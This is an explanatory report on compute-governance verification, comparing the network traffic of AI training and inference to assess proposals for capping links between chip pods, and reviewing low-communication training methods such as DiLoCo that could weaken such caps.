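# Limiting Communication Between AI Chips to Verify or Prevent Large Training Runs

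## What chips exchange during training, and what a verifier could limit

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that exchange data almost constantly. Running a finished model for users (inference) requires far less exchange between separate groups of chips. Several proposals for verifying international agreements on AI rely on this difference. They involve restricting or recording the traffic between groups of chips, so that an outsider could tell that no large training run is under way.

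Suppose two states agree to forbid training runs above a certain size. One of them has a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and says they are used only to answer queries with an existing model. The other state wants to check this, but it cannot see the code or the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), because the owner treats both as secrets. It may be able to inspect the wiring and measure how much data passes along it.

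In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. They have the United States and China in mind, so they assume that a cheater would have the resources of a state. The prover runs the chips and wants to show compliance, and the verifier checks it. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use these terms for a small working prototype of such a check.

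### One training step and one request

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, divides one training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through all the layers and predicts the next token at every position. Engineers call the numbers that pass from layer to layer activations. The backward pass starts from the error in those predictions and goes through the layers in reverse, calculating how a small change to each weight would change the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight and so about as large as the model. In the third phase, the chip repeats this for many small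 batches and adds up the gradients, because a full batch for a large model holds roughly one to ten million tokens and rarely fits in memory. In the fourth phase, the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into corrections, changes the weights.

A single chip doing all of this would not need to send anything over a link, but it would have too little memory and be too slow to train a large model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its training software, calculates the memory that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, needs during training: about 810 GB for the weights, 1,620 GB for gradients, 4,860 GB for the optimiser's records and 5,575 GB for activations. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has at most 288 GB of fast memory, so a trainer would need at least 45 of them just to hold this data. Avesani and colleagues roughly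 estimate that a single chip would take more than three years to train even a model of 1.3 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

When several chips train on different text, they must combine their gradients before they update the weights. They usually do this with an operation called all-reduce, in which each chip contributes a list of numbers and ends up with the sum of all the lists. The tutorial's example is a small model with 128 million weights on eight chips. At two bytes per number, its gradient takes 256 MB. If each chip sent its list to the seven others, it would send 1.8 GB per step. In the common ring method, the chips pass pieces of the list around a circle, adding as they go, and then pass the finished sums around once more. With p chips and a list of size M, each chip sends 2(p − 1)/p × M, which is 448 MB here and always less than 2M. If a central server collected the gradients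 and returned the sum, each chip would only need to send M and receive M. A trainer can get below that only by compressing the gradient or exchanging it less often, as low-communication training methods do.

Inference produces very different traffic from training. The user's prompt arrives as tokens, and the chips run a forward pass over it, then further forward passes to generate the answer, which is sent out as tokens. They run no backward pass and compute no gradients, and copies of the model serving different users don't need to exchange data. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token, enough to give each of the 128,000 entries in Llama's vocabulary its own number.

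Scher and Thiergart compare training and inference traffic for groups of 128 chips, each group holding one copy of Llama 3.1 405B. In training, a group would have to send about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s, and receive as much. In inference, it would receive about 85 KB/s of tokens, a ratio of 1.5 million. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose project Scher supervised, do similar arithmetic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. They assume a training step of 10 seconds, which gives about 134 GB/s each way, against 1.4 MB/s for inference on 72 chips, a ratio of roughly 100,000. The two ratios differ mostly because of serving speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, about thirty times what Scher and Thiergart took from Meta's published figures. Both ratios are paper estimates, and both are enormous, but their size depends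 a good deal on how fast the prover's chips serve text, so the verifier will need a way to find that speed.

### Four ways to divide the work

The amount of data that crosses a given link depends on how the trainer divides the work. In data parallelism, the simplest method, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. An all-reduce then combines the gradients once per step. These exchanges are large but relatively infrequent. In the eight-chip example, each chip processes 65,536 tokens between exchanges, which takes about 0.6 seconds at the speed Avesani and colleagues measured, and then joins a 256 MB all-reduce. The copies can sit in different racks, or in different buildings if the links are fast enough. Some variants save memory by also splitting the weights among the copies. The chips then have to fetch the missing weights before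 each pass, which raises total traffic by about half.

A trainer who uses pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. Each chip runs a few consecutive layers and sends its activations only to the next chip. In the backward pass, the corresponding gradients travel the other way. For the small model, each transfer is about 50 MB, once forward and once back for every mini-batch of 32 text sequences. A chip cannot start until its neighbour's data arrives, so a slow link leaves all the chips after it idle. The volume depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layers, not directly on the total number of weights, so for a very large model a pipeline can load the network less than data parallelism does. It still sends much more data than inference. Between two layers of Llama 3.1 405B, a single token is represented by 16,384 numbers, about 33 KB, whereas the token itself fits in 17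 bits.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip does part of a matrix multiplication, and the chips must combine their results before the next one can start, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the tutorial's small-model example, the chips perform a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. With twelve layers, that makes 48 all-reduces per mini-batch, whereas data parallelism in the same example needs one after every two mini-batches. Delay matters as much as capacity, since small waits quickly add up over so many exchanges. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within one server or another group of chips joined by very fast links.

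Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large number of separate sub-networks (experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 685 billion weights in total but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. At each of these layers, every token's activations travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts (dispatch), and the results travel back (combine). The volume of traffic grows with the number of tokens and the number of experts chosen per token, but hardly at all with the total number of experts. NVIDIA reports that, without optimisation, these exchanges can take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3, and that links between servers are five to ten times slower than links within them. *HybridEP* (2025), a paper on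 spreading experts over several data centres, describes the traffic as so large and frequent that engineers deploy expert parallelism almost exclusively inside high-performance clusters.

Large runs combine these methods. Developers usually run tensor parallelism over the fastest links and pipeline and data parallelism over the slower ones. Scher and Thiergart write that 128 chips together held one copy of the model for most of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining, and that many such groups ran in data parallel.

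Inference on a large model needs the same exchanges within each copy, because the model is still too big for one chip. A verifier therefore cannot throttle every link without slowing inference too. The proposals divide chips into pods, each of which the limit treats as one unit and can hold and run a model by itself. They keep links inside a pod fast and restrict only traffic between the pod and everything outside it. This limit mostly affects data-parallel traffic, plus activations if a pipeline runs through several pods. It does not restrict training a model small enough to train inside a single pod, a gap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge.

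### How fast the links are

Engineers tend to quote links inside a machine in bytes per second and network links in bits per second. The proposed limits use both units. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, for example, write 1–10 Mb/s in one place and 1 MB/s in another. These figures are consistent because a byte is eight bits, so 1 MB/s is 8 Mb/s.

Within a rack, NVIDIA's NVLink connects up to 72 Rubin chips at 3.6 TB/s per chip, counting both directions. NVIDIA lists 1.8 TB/s for the preceding Blackwell generation and 0.9 TB/s for Hopper, the generation of the H100. Between racks, a Rubin chip has 1.6 Tb/s of network capacity and a Blackwell chip has 800 Gb/s. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an account of the company's Fairwater data centres, also gives 800 Gb/s for a network design that can connect hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips.

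Figures for links between sites are harder to find. Microsoft reports adding more than 120,000 fibre miles in a year for a dedicated network between its AI sites, without giving a speed, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes several sites supporting one training job. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometres. An owner willing to pay for fibre can evidently get very fast links over long distances. Clusters that nobody has deliberately linked have slower connections, at about 1 Gb/s according to slides from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Home internet is slower still, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* takes 60 Mb/s as a typical upload speed.

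| Link | Speed as quoted | One way, in bytes | Time to send 810 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a rack (Rubin) | 3.6 TB/s per chip, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | under half a second |
| Between racks (Rubin) | 1.6 Tb/s per chip | 200 GB/s | 4 seconds |
| Between ordinary clusters | 1 Gb/s | 125 MB/s | 1.8 hours |
| Home upload | 60 Mb/s | 7.5 MB/s | 30 hours |

The last column gives the time to send one uncompressed set of Llama 3.1 405B gradients over a single link at full speed. Inside a data centre, a pod uses the links of many chips at once, so real exchanges there take less time than the table shows. The big drop, by a factor of 1,600, is between the second and third rows.

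Long-distance training already happens. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes one developer's training across its own distant data centres from community projects that pool chips over the internet with no central coordinator. It names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described a system that trains models across facilities at internet-scale bandwidth by fitting the exchanges into longer stretches of computation.

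### Capping, measuring and inspecting

Everything above about gradients describes pretraining, in which a developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and updates all the weights at every step. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model generates rollouts, which are answers or sequences of actions. A scoring procedure grades them, and the trainer updates the weights from the graded results. Generating rollouts is inference, which does not itself change the weights, so much of the traffic in reinforcement learning resembles that of a data centre serving customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this resemblance among the weaknesses of interconnect limits but do not test it.

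A verifier with access to the links around a pod can cap the traffic, measure it or inspect it. Discussions of "interconnect limits" often fail to distinguish capping from measuring, which serve different purposes.

A cap, or interconnect limit in the strict sense, is equipment that limits how much data can pass per second between the pod and the outside. Scher and Thiergart imagine chips with links of more than 400 Gb/s inside the pod and a tiny fraction of that beyond it. An inspector could confirm the limit by examining the hardware, without access to code. Because the cap is already in place, it slows a forbidden run even if no one is monitoring at the time.

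Measuring counts the traffic without changing the links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put a small monitoring program on each server, which reported bytes and packets to a database every 15 seconds, and set alarms for traffic above a threshold. The reports show only how much data was sent, and only after the fact. They are also coarse. Training traffic comes in millisecond bursts with computation in between, but in the prototype these bursts appeared as a flat line at the average rate. For a complete total, a verifier would have to monitor every network, since data centres commonly run one for exchanges between chips and another for storage, logging and management. In this design the prover's own machines produce the numbers, so the verifier would need more than the counts themselves to trust them.

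To inspect the content of traffic, a verifier can use a network tap, which copies the traffic on a link so that it can be recorded and checked. One way to check it is recomputation, which means rerunning a recorded piece of work on trusted hardware to see whether the declared program produces the recorded output. The verifier can learn far more this way than from a byte count, but inspection is also far more demanding for the prover. Bytes can be counted while encrypted, whereas inspection requires someone whom both sides accept to handle the actual prompts and answers. Avesani and colleagues point out that standard tools can often capture the Ethernet-based traffic between servers, while links inside a server, such as NVLink, are hard to inspect without special hardware.

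Loading a model shows how capping traffic, counting it and inspecting its content differ. Before a pod can serve Llama 3.1 405B, it must load about 810 GB of weights, as much data as a full gradient. A cap tight enough to stop training would also delay loading, so the parties would have to agree on an exception. A counter would record one large transfer, inbound only and seldom repeated, unlike the traffic in training. An inspector who read the content could check that the data were the weights of the declared model.

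In this debate, "feasible" can mean either that a limit would hinder the forbidden run enough or that permitted work could continue under it. A cap never makes training strictly impossible, but it can make it much slower. If a step takes 6 seconds to compute and the exchange then takes 60, the run takes about ten times as long, and Scher and Thiergart aim for a slowdown of around a hundred times. Any such figure assumes a particular training algorithm, and developers keep finding ways to send less data. The limit must also allow permitted work, such as serving users, loading new versions of a model and perhaps some research, without more disruption than the prover will accept. Every tightening that slows the forbidden run also restricts this work, so the parties need a limit that slows training enough while leaving the data centre usable.

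## The case for capping traffic between groups of chips

The idea of capping traffic between groups of chips comes from American export policy. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper on restrictions that manufacturers could build into AI chips. They discuss two mechanisms that could limit the uses of US-designed high-performance chips, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The paper's subtitle refers to exempting products from two export-control categories, which cover advanced chips and computers containing them. If a buyer could not use a chip for the purposes that worry the US government, the government might not need to block its sale.

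One of their mechanisms was the fixed set, in which the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each to exchange data at high speed only with the others in that pod. The chips can still communicate with the outside, but so slowly that combining many pods into one large training cluster becomes very difficult. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a later survey, adds that the chips should test for altered firmware or extra connections and stop working if they detect any. It also describes a looser alternative, the adjustable cap, in which each chip carries a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with a limited number of authorised chips. A regulator can raise or lower that number later. The fixed set is less practical in one respect, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and the operator has to be able to replace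 them.

Export policy is still well suited to imposing such a cap. rebuilding.tech's *conditional export controls on ai chips*, a US policy proposal, lists the sale of chips in fixed sets among the conditions the government could attach to exports. But rules on new chips would not affect the millions already in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares limits built into chips with limits installed in the data centre. Chip-level limits would probably take several years of research and require manufacturers' cooperation, but they should last longer. A data centre could install low-speed cables or physically separate its pods much sooner, without new chips, but someone would have to keep monitoring the building.

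Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set by moving the restriction from the chip to the networking equipment, so that a prover could apply it to chips it already owns. In their version, each pod connects to the rest of the data centre through a device with a physical switch. One setting allows ordinary speeds, such as 400 Gb/s, and the other allows only very low speeds, such as 1 Mb/s. An inspector can see which setting is in use. The disadvantage compared with the original fixed set is that the verifier needs physical access to the data centre. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the technical feasibility as high and estimated that the equipment could be ready in less than two years, whereas they expected most other verification methods to need years of research first.

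### Why a cap should stop training but not inference

The argument relies on three claims: a large training run needs far more chips than one pod contains, pods training the same model have to exchange updates, and these updates are vastly larger than the text a pod receives and produces when it serves users. If all three are true, a cap set above the traffic needed for inference but below the traffic needed for training will stop a large training run, or slow it until it is no longer worth doing, without affecting inference.

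Llama 3.1 405B illustrates why large training runs need many pods. For most of its pretraining, each group of 128 H100 chips processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 131,000 tokens every 6.2 seconds. At that pace, a single group would need about a year and a half for each trillion tokens, and developers train on many trillions. Meta trained the model on more than a hundred such groups at once, processing about 16 million tokens per step.

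The pods must exchange updates, or each would end up with its own model, trained on a small share of the text. A full gradient is the same size no matter how little text the pod has just processed. For Llama 3.1 405B, it takes up as much space as 380 billion tokens.

A pod must be large enough to hold the model and serve it efficiently. A server with eight H100s cannot hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight, so the minimum is slightly more than eight chips, and Scher and Thiergart think that pods of around 128 chips would be considerably more efficient. Pods much larger than that, however, would allow too much training inside a single pod. Scher and Thiergart note that small pods could also limit the use of very large models, because a data centre with isolated pods of four chips could not serve such a model efficiently.

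### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart used low estimates for training traffic and high estimates for inference traffic, to test whether the gap between them would hold under unfavourable assumptions. Their training estimate is 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s each way. They assumed that a central server averages the gradients because this requires the least traffic from each pod.

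The inference estimate starts from speeds that Meta published for 16 chips, which could read about 5,000 tokens of prompt text per second. A pod of 128 chips would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB/s at 17 bits per token. Generating answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, so a pod would send out only about 17 KB/s. The estimate uses the higher figure, as if the pod did almost nothing but read prompts. A second calculation, done as a check, gives the rate at which text enters a pod during training. The 131,000 tokens of one step take up 278 KB, which works out to 45 KB/s, the same order of magnitude. Compression could shrink the text much further, probably to less than one bit per token.

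Training traffic is thus about 1.5 million times larger, but a verifier could not place a cap just anywhere in this gap, because a prover can train with much less communication than Meta did. Low-communication training lets each pod train alone for many steps (inner steps) before it exchanges a compressed update. In experiments that Scher and Thiergart reviewed, copies of models with 150 million and 1.1 billion weights trained alone for 125 to 500 steps with little or no loss of quality. They also cite a compression method that made gradients 117 times smaller during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Based on these results, they assumed that exchanges could be 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller. A pod would then send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, while it continued to compute.

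The proposed cap is meant to slow even this lower-bandwidth run about a hundredfold. Dividing 13.1 MB/s by 100 gives 131 KB/s, and the proposed cap is 125 KB/s in each direction, which is exactly 1 Mb/s.

| Traffic of one pod | In bytes | In bits | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, full gradients at every step | 131 GB/s | 1.05 Tb/s | about 1,000,000 times |
| Training, with the allowance for low-communication methods | 13.1 MB/s | 105 Mb/s | about 100 times |
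| Suggested cap | 125 KB/s | 1 Mb/s | 1 |
| Inference, reading prompts | 85 KB/s | 0.68 Mb/s | 0.7 |
| Inference, writing answers | 17 KB/s | 0.14 Mb/s | 0.1 |

Under this cap, a pod would compute for about ten minutes and then spend 18 hours sending its compressed update. A three-month training run would instead take 25 years. Few governments would break a treaty to get a model decades later, although a prover could in principle wait that long.

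Allowing for low-communication methods uses up a factor of 10,000 from the original ratio of 1.5 million, and the intended slowdown uses up another factor of 100. That leaves the cap at about 1.5 times the traffic of a busy inference pod. If a pod served text twice as fast as assumed, the cap would have to rise, and the slowdown would shrink accordingly. Token compression, which Scher and Thiergart left out of the calculation, would restore some of the margin. Even so, the parties have less freedom in choosing a cap than one might expect from the huge ratio that makes the proposal attractive.

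### When the model is spread over several pods

All of this assumes data parallelism. If a pipeline runs through several pods, the pods exchange activations and never a full gradient. For Llama 3.1 405B, the traffic in both directions would be about 31,000 times as large as the tokens. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously estimate a ratio of 1,000 or more. Either ratio is much smaller than the one for data parallelism, so they checked whether their cap would still be low enough.

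Their example is a chain of 128 pods with 128 H100s each, which together train a model 128 times as deep as Llama. They assumed unusually narrow layers, with only 5,000 numbers per token, which favours the trainer. Each token then takes 80,000 bits to send, so a 1 Mb/s link can carry 12.5 tokens per second. Every token has to pass through every link, so the whole chain runs at that speed. If the trainer could compress the activations by a factor of 100, the chain would process 1,250 tokens per second and take about 25 years to train on a trillion tokens.

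They find the compressed case about 2,000 times slower than Llama's own training, which ran at 2.6 million tokens per second. This overstates the effect of the cap, because a model 128 times as deep needs roughly 128 times as much computation per token. Even with perfect links, the same chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second. The cap slows the run from that rate by a factor of about 1,600 without compression, but only about 16 with it. The conclusion that such a run would be hopelessly slow still holds, but partly because 16,384 H100s are too few for a model of that size. With more or faster chips in each pod, the links would account for more of the delay.

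Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that is developing such a system, adds that training a model takes much more memory than serving one. Each pod in its design is one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with 13.5 TB of fast memory. At one byte per weight, this is enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights, the company's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Training a model ten times larger than Fable, at 8 to 16 bytes per weight, would take 480 to 960 TB, the memory of 36 to 71 pods.

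Most low-communication methods assume that each pod can hold a full copy of the model. If no pod can, activations and other traffic that would normally stay inside a pod have to cross the capped links continually, not just once every hundred steps. The design also makes pipelines harder, because pods have no direct connections to one another and a router sends each incoming request to a random pod. A pipeline needs to send each result to the pod that holds the next layers.

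Lucid Computing estimates that a trainer in this situation would need at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. Its reference run, on 40 trillion tokens, would take 110 years on one unrestricted pod, or three months on about 440 pods. The company produced these estimates with an AI research tool. It has not yet built the system or let anyone try to defeat it, so the figures deserve less weight than the memory argument behind them.

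Lucid Computing's design caps traffic at 1 Gb/s per pod, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's figure, which leaves room for faster chips and for images. But the cap would do little to stop smaller models. With Scher and Thiergart's allowance for low-communication methods, a Llama-sized run needs 13.1 MB/s per pod, and Lucid's cap permits 125 MB/s. Lucid accepts that its guarantees are weaker below the current frontier. A verifier who wants to stop only models much larger than today's can therefore allow a lot of bandwidth, as long as the pods stay small. Stopping models of today's size requires a cap closer to 1 Mb/s.

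### Loading the model

A strict cap would also slow the loading of models. At 125 KB/s, a pod would need 75 days to load the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, and the operator would face the same wait with every new version of the model. Scher and Thiergart say that a data centre would be unusable under such a rule.

Their remedy is to let the equipment switch to high speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the weights would arrive in about 16 seconds. This weakens the cap less than it might seem to, because 48 hours at Llama's pace is about 28,000 training steps, and the experiments behind their allowance went no further than 500 steps between exchanges. They also want separate limits for data entering and leaving a pod, so the equipment could presumably raise the speed of inbound data alone.

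They left the details to others, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin have since suggested several ways to handle the exception. The parties could judge compliance by total traffic over a longer period, or they could exempt rare bursts. A stricter option is to send the weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would pass them to the pod only after confirming that the prover may load this model. This would close most of the gap, but it is less simple than the original idea because a trusted machine would have to handle the prover's most valuable secret. Exempting rare bursts requires no access to the weights, and seems the better choice if the parties can agree on how rare and how large the bursts may be.

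### A claim about what the chips cannot do

A prover who wants to show exactly what its chips are doing has to let someone examine or rerun the work. The agreement Scher and Thiergart have in mind requires less. It forbids large training runs, so the verifier only needs to establish that the chips cannot be part of one.

A verifier can rely on a cap without knowing what the chips are computing. The pod cannot send more than 1 Mb/s, whatever program its chips run. The prover may encrypt all its traffic and does not have to disclose its algorithms, weights or training data. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart expect that a verifier using indirect signs, such as power consumption, would struggle to tell training from inference if a state were trying to mislead it.

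Capping traffic between pods does not stop a single pod from training a model by itself. Assuming the usual six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token, one pod of 128 H100s working at Llama's pace could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If the agreement set its threshold well above that figure, the verifier could be fairly confident that no isolated pod would reach it within a year. A lower threshold would require smaller pods or another verification method.

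Scher and Thiergart propose that the parties first locate all the relevant chips, set aside those that could not contribute to a large run, and then account for the working hours of the rest. The prover succeeds if the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. Capping traffic between pods would account for a large share of the hours at once, without anyone examining individual jobs, and the verifier could reserve its more intrusive methods for the chips that need fast links.

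Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that people without technical training can understand a cap, which might make it easier to win support for an agreement. A developer could also adopt one before any law required it.

The equipment is also easy to replace, so the parties could resume large training runs if they later decided these were safe. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could do the same, a risk that Scher and Thiergart compare to the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They think an agreement meant to last for decades would need something more permanent. An easy exit may help when two rival states have to reach an agreement quickly, since neither has to permanently give up its ability to train large models.

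### Where the figures are rough

Scher and Thiergart present 1 Mb/s as an illustration and say that setting a real limit would require extensive discussions with developers. They consider inference speed a major source of error. They scaled up a figure for 16 chips to 128, although larger groups may well serve more text per chip, and they found little public data on large inference clusters. Developers also have many ways to make inference faster, so Scher and Thiergart propose smaller pods for operators that do. Images, audio and video add uncertainty because the calculation covers only text. They suggest keeping many pods text-only and adding oversight for those that handle larger files.

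The allowance for low-communication training is less certain. It is the product of two factors of 100 from different experiments, one of them on fine-tuning, and no one had shown that the savings multiply in full in a run of this size. The true figure could be lower, which would make the cap stricter than necessary, or higher. The allowance is also based on methods known in 2024 and leaves no margin for later ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites progress in such methods as a reason to use fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation.

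For pipelines, they point out that activations grow more slowly than the number of weights as models get larger, and that new architectures might allow much stronger compression. They assume throughout that the capped link is the only way out of the pod, which inspectors would have to confirm on site. They also concede that a cap would be much less effective if developers came to spend most of their training computation generating text to learn from, since a pod can do that as ordinary inference.

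They did not abandon the proposal despite this. They think better training methods are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and tokens completely, and they expect the parties to revise the limit as methods improve. But in the example they give, the cap is already only 1.5 times what inference needs, so the parties could not lower it much further without compressing the text or slowing permitted work. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the minimum communication a large training run needs.

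## The case that large models can be trained over slow links

Machine-learning researchers have been trying to lower that minimum for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to treaties. One reason is electricity. According to Kryś and colleagues, the largest training runs of mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Few single sites can supply that much, so developers want to combine several smaller ones. Another reason is hardware failure. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training one failure can halt all the other chips.

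Both problems would shrink if groups of chips could train separately and exchange results only occasionally. Researchers who work on such methods regard exchanging results after every step as largely a habit. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that ordinary data parallelism became dominant because it suited the available hardware and software, which engineers then spent years tuning for it. If they are right, a verifier cannot infer how much traffic a large run needs from how much today's large runs produce.

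### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, published the method on which most of the later work builds. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. It adapts federated averaging, an older technique for training on data spread over many devices, to language models. One round runs as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H inner steps, using AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models. The sites exchange nothing during this time, so their copies gradually diverge.
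3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is the pseudo-gradient, which has one number per weight and is therefore as large as an ordinary gradient.
4. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, treats the average as if it were an ordinary gradient and applies it to the weights from the start of the round. Every site copies the result, and the next round begins.

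The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the earlier updates to each new one. Changes that point the same way from round to round build up, while random ones tend to cancel. In the 2023 trials, this produced better models than plain averaging. The method becomes ordinary data parallelism if the sites exchange updates after every step and use plain gradient descent. It amounts to averaging several finished models if they exchange updates only once, at the end.

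The first experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models were tiny (60 to 400 million weights). In the main one, the researchers trained a 150-million-weight model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then continued for another 64,000 on eight sites that communicated once every 500 steps. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism, which used the same amount of computation and 500 times as much traffic. The method also worked when each site had a different kind of text, and when the sites started from random weights instead of a partly trained model.

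### How much traffic remains

A site's average traffic in each direction is

average traffic = (N × b) / (c × H × t)

where N is the number of weights, b the bytes per weight before compression, c the compression factor, H the number of inner steps and t the seconds per step. The result is in bytes per second. For Llama 3.1 405B, setting c and H both to 1 gives Scher and Thiergart's 131 GB/s, and setting both to 100 gives their 13.1 MB/s. The formula assumes that a central server does the averaging. With the ring method, traffic nearly doubles when there are many sites.

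The link usually has to be faster than this average, because in the original DiLoCo the chips wait during each exchange. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60. Chips that exchange after every step spend only about 6% of their time computing, a share engineers call compute utilisation. If they exchange every 500 steps, they compute for 2,000 seconds and wait for 60, which raises utilisation to 97%. To reach 95%, a site must send its whole update in one nineteenth of the time it spent computing, so the link must be 19 times as fast as the average given by the formula.

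*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for Llama 3.1 405B, with steps of 26 seconds and an exchange every 300 steps. The formula gives about 0.83 Gb/s. In the simulation, a link of 0.7 Gb/s kept the chips busy half the time. Reaching 95% utilisation required 13.3 Gb/s, compared with 324 Gb/s for ordinary data parallelism. Exchanging rarely therefore greatly reduces the bandwidth needed, but without further measures a site still needs a very fast connection that it uses only for short periods.

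### Streaming, overlap and compression

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronises them at different times. The sites still exchange each fragment once every H steps, so total traffic stays the same, but they never have to send the whole model at once. For a model with 24 layers and three layers per fragment, this cuts peak traffic by a factor of eight.

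Overlap removes the waiting by letting a site continue training while it sends a fragment. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, the site merges it with its own weights, which have changed in the meantime. The update is therefore slightly out of date, which could harm the model. Douillard and colleagues found that the loss, the model's average prediction error on held-out text, rose by less than 0.2% with delays of up to 10 steps. They recommend delays of no more than 5 steps, since longer ones improved utilisation little further. With both streaming and overlap, the link's speed can be much closer to the average that the formula gives.

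Unlike these two techniques, quantization reduces the number of bytes, by storing each number less precisely. Douillard and colleagues send each value of the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits instead of 16 or 32, and the receiving site averages the values at full precision so that rounding errors don't accumulate. They saw no loss of quality, even in models with a billion weights or more. There does seem to be a minimum precision, however. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) later reported that 4-bit updates raised the loss of a 2-billion-weight model by 0.09%, whereas 2-bit updates raised it by 32%.

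Sparsification omits most of the values, so a site might send only the largest 1 or 2% of the numbers in its pseudo-gradient, along with their positions. Douillard and colleagues tried setting values to zero and got clearly worse results than with quantization. They do not mention error feedback, which later made the approach workable. With error feedback, each site keeps a record of everything it has left out and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient before choosing what to send. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction adds up until it is large enough to send, so compression mostly delays information instead of destroying it.

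SparseLoCo, the method used for the largest run so far, combines all of this with DiLoCo. It cuts the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest from each. Each value sent takes 14 bits, 2 for the value itself and 12 for its position in the block. Since only one value is sent for every 64 weights, this averages about 0.22 bits per weight, 146 times less than sending every value in 32 bits. Error feedback is the most likely reason that SparseLoCo works with 2-bit values, which failed in the Decoupled DiLoCo test.

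One might expect larger models to need faster links, since the pseudo-gradient grows with the model. But a larger model also takes longer to compute. With six operations per weight per token, a step takes 6 × N × B / F seconds, where B is the number of tokens a site processes per step and F is its speed in FLOP per second. Putting this into the traffic formula gives

average traffic = (b × F) / (6 × c × H × B)

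and the size of the model drops out. What matters is how fast the site computes and how many tokens it processes between exchanges. This agrees with the simulations by Douillard and colleagues, in which models of 1, 10 and 100 billion weights all reached 95% utilisation at about 1 to 5 Gb/s, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s. Larger batches reduce traffic further, and Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates them much better than ordinary training does. Its best batch size also grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. So the traffic problem should not get worse as models grow, provided that each site can hold the model.

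### How good the models are

Douillard and colleagues tested all three of their changes together on a model with a billion weights, using two copies that communicated every 100 steps. After 250 billion tokens, the loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary data parallelism. The two copies had exchanged 11 terabytes, 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes for ordinary training. They estimated that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gb/s link and 6.75 hours over an infinitely fast one. Ordinary data parallelism would take 1,097 hours over the 1 Gb/s link.

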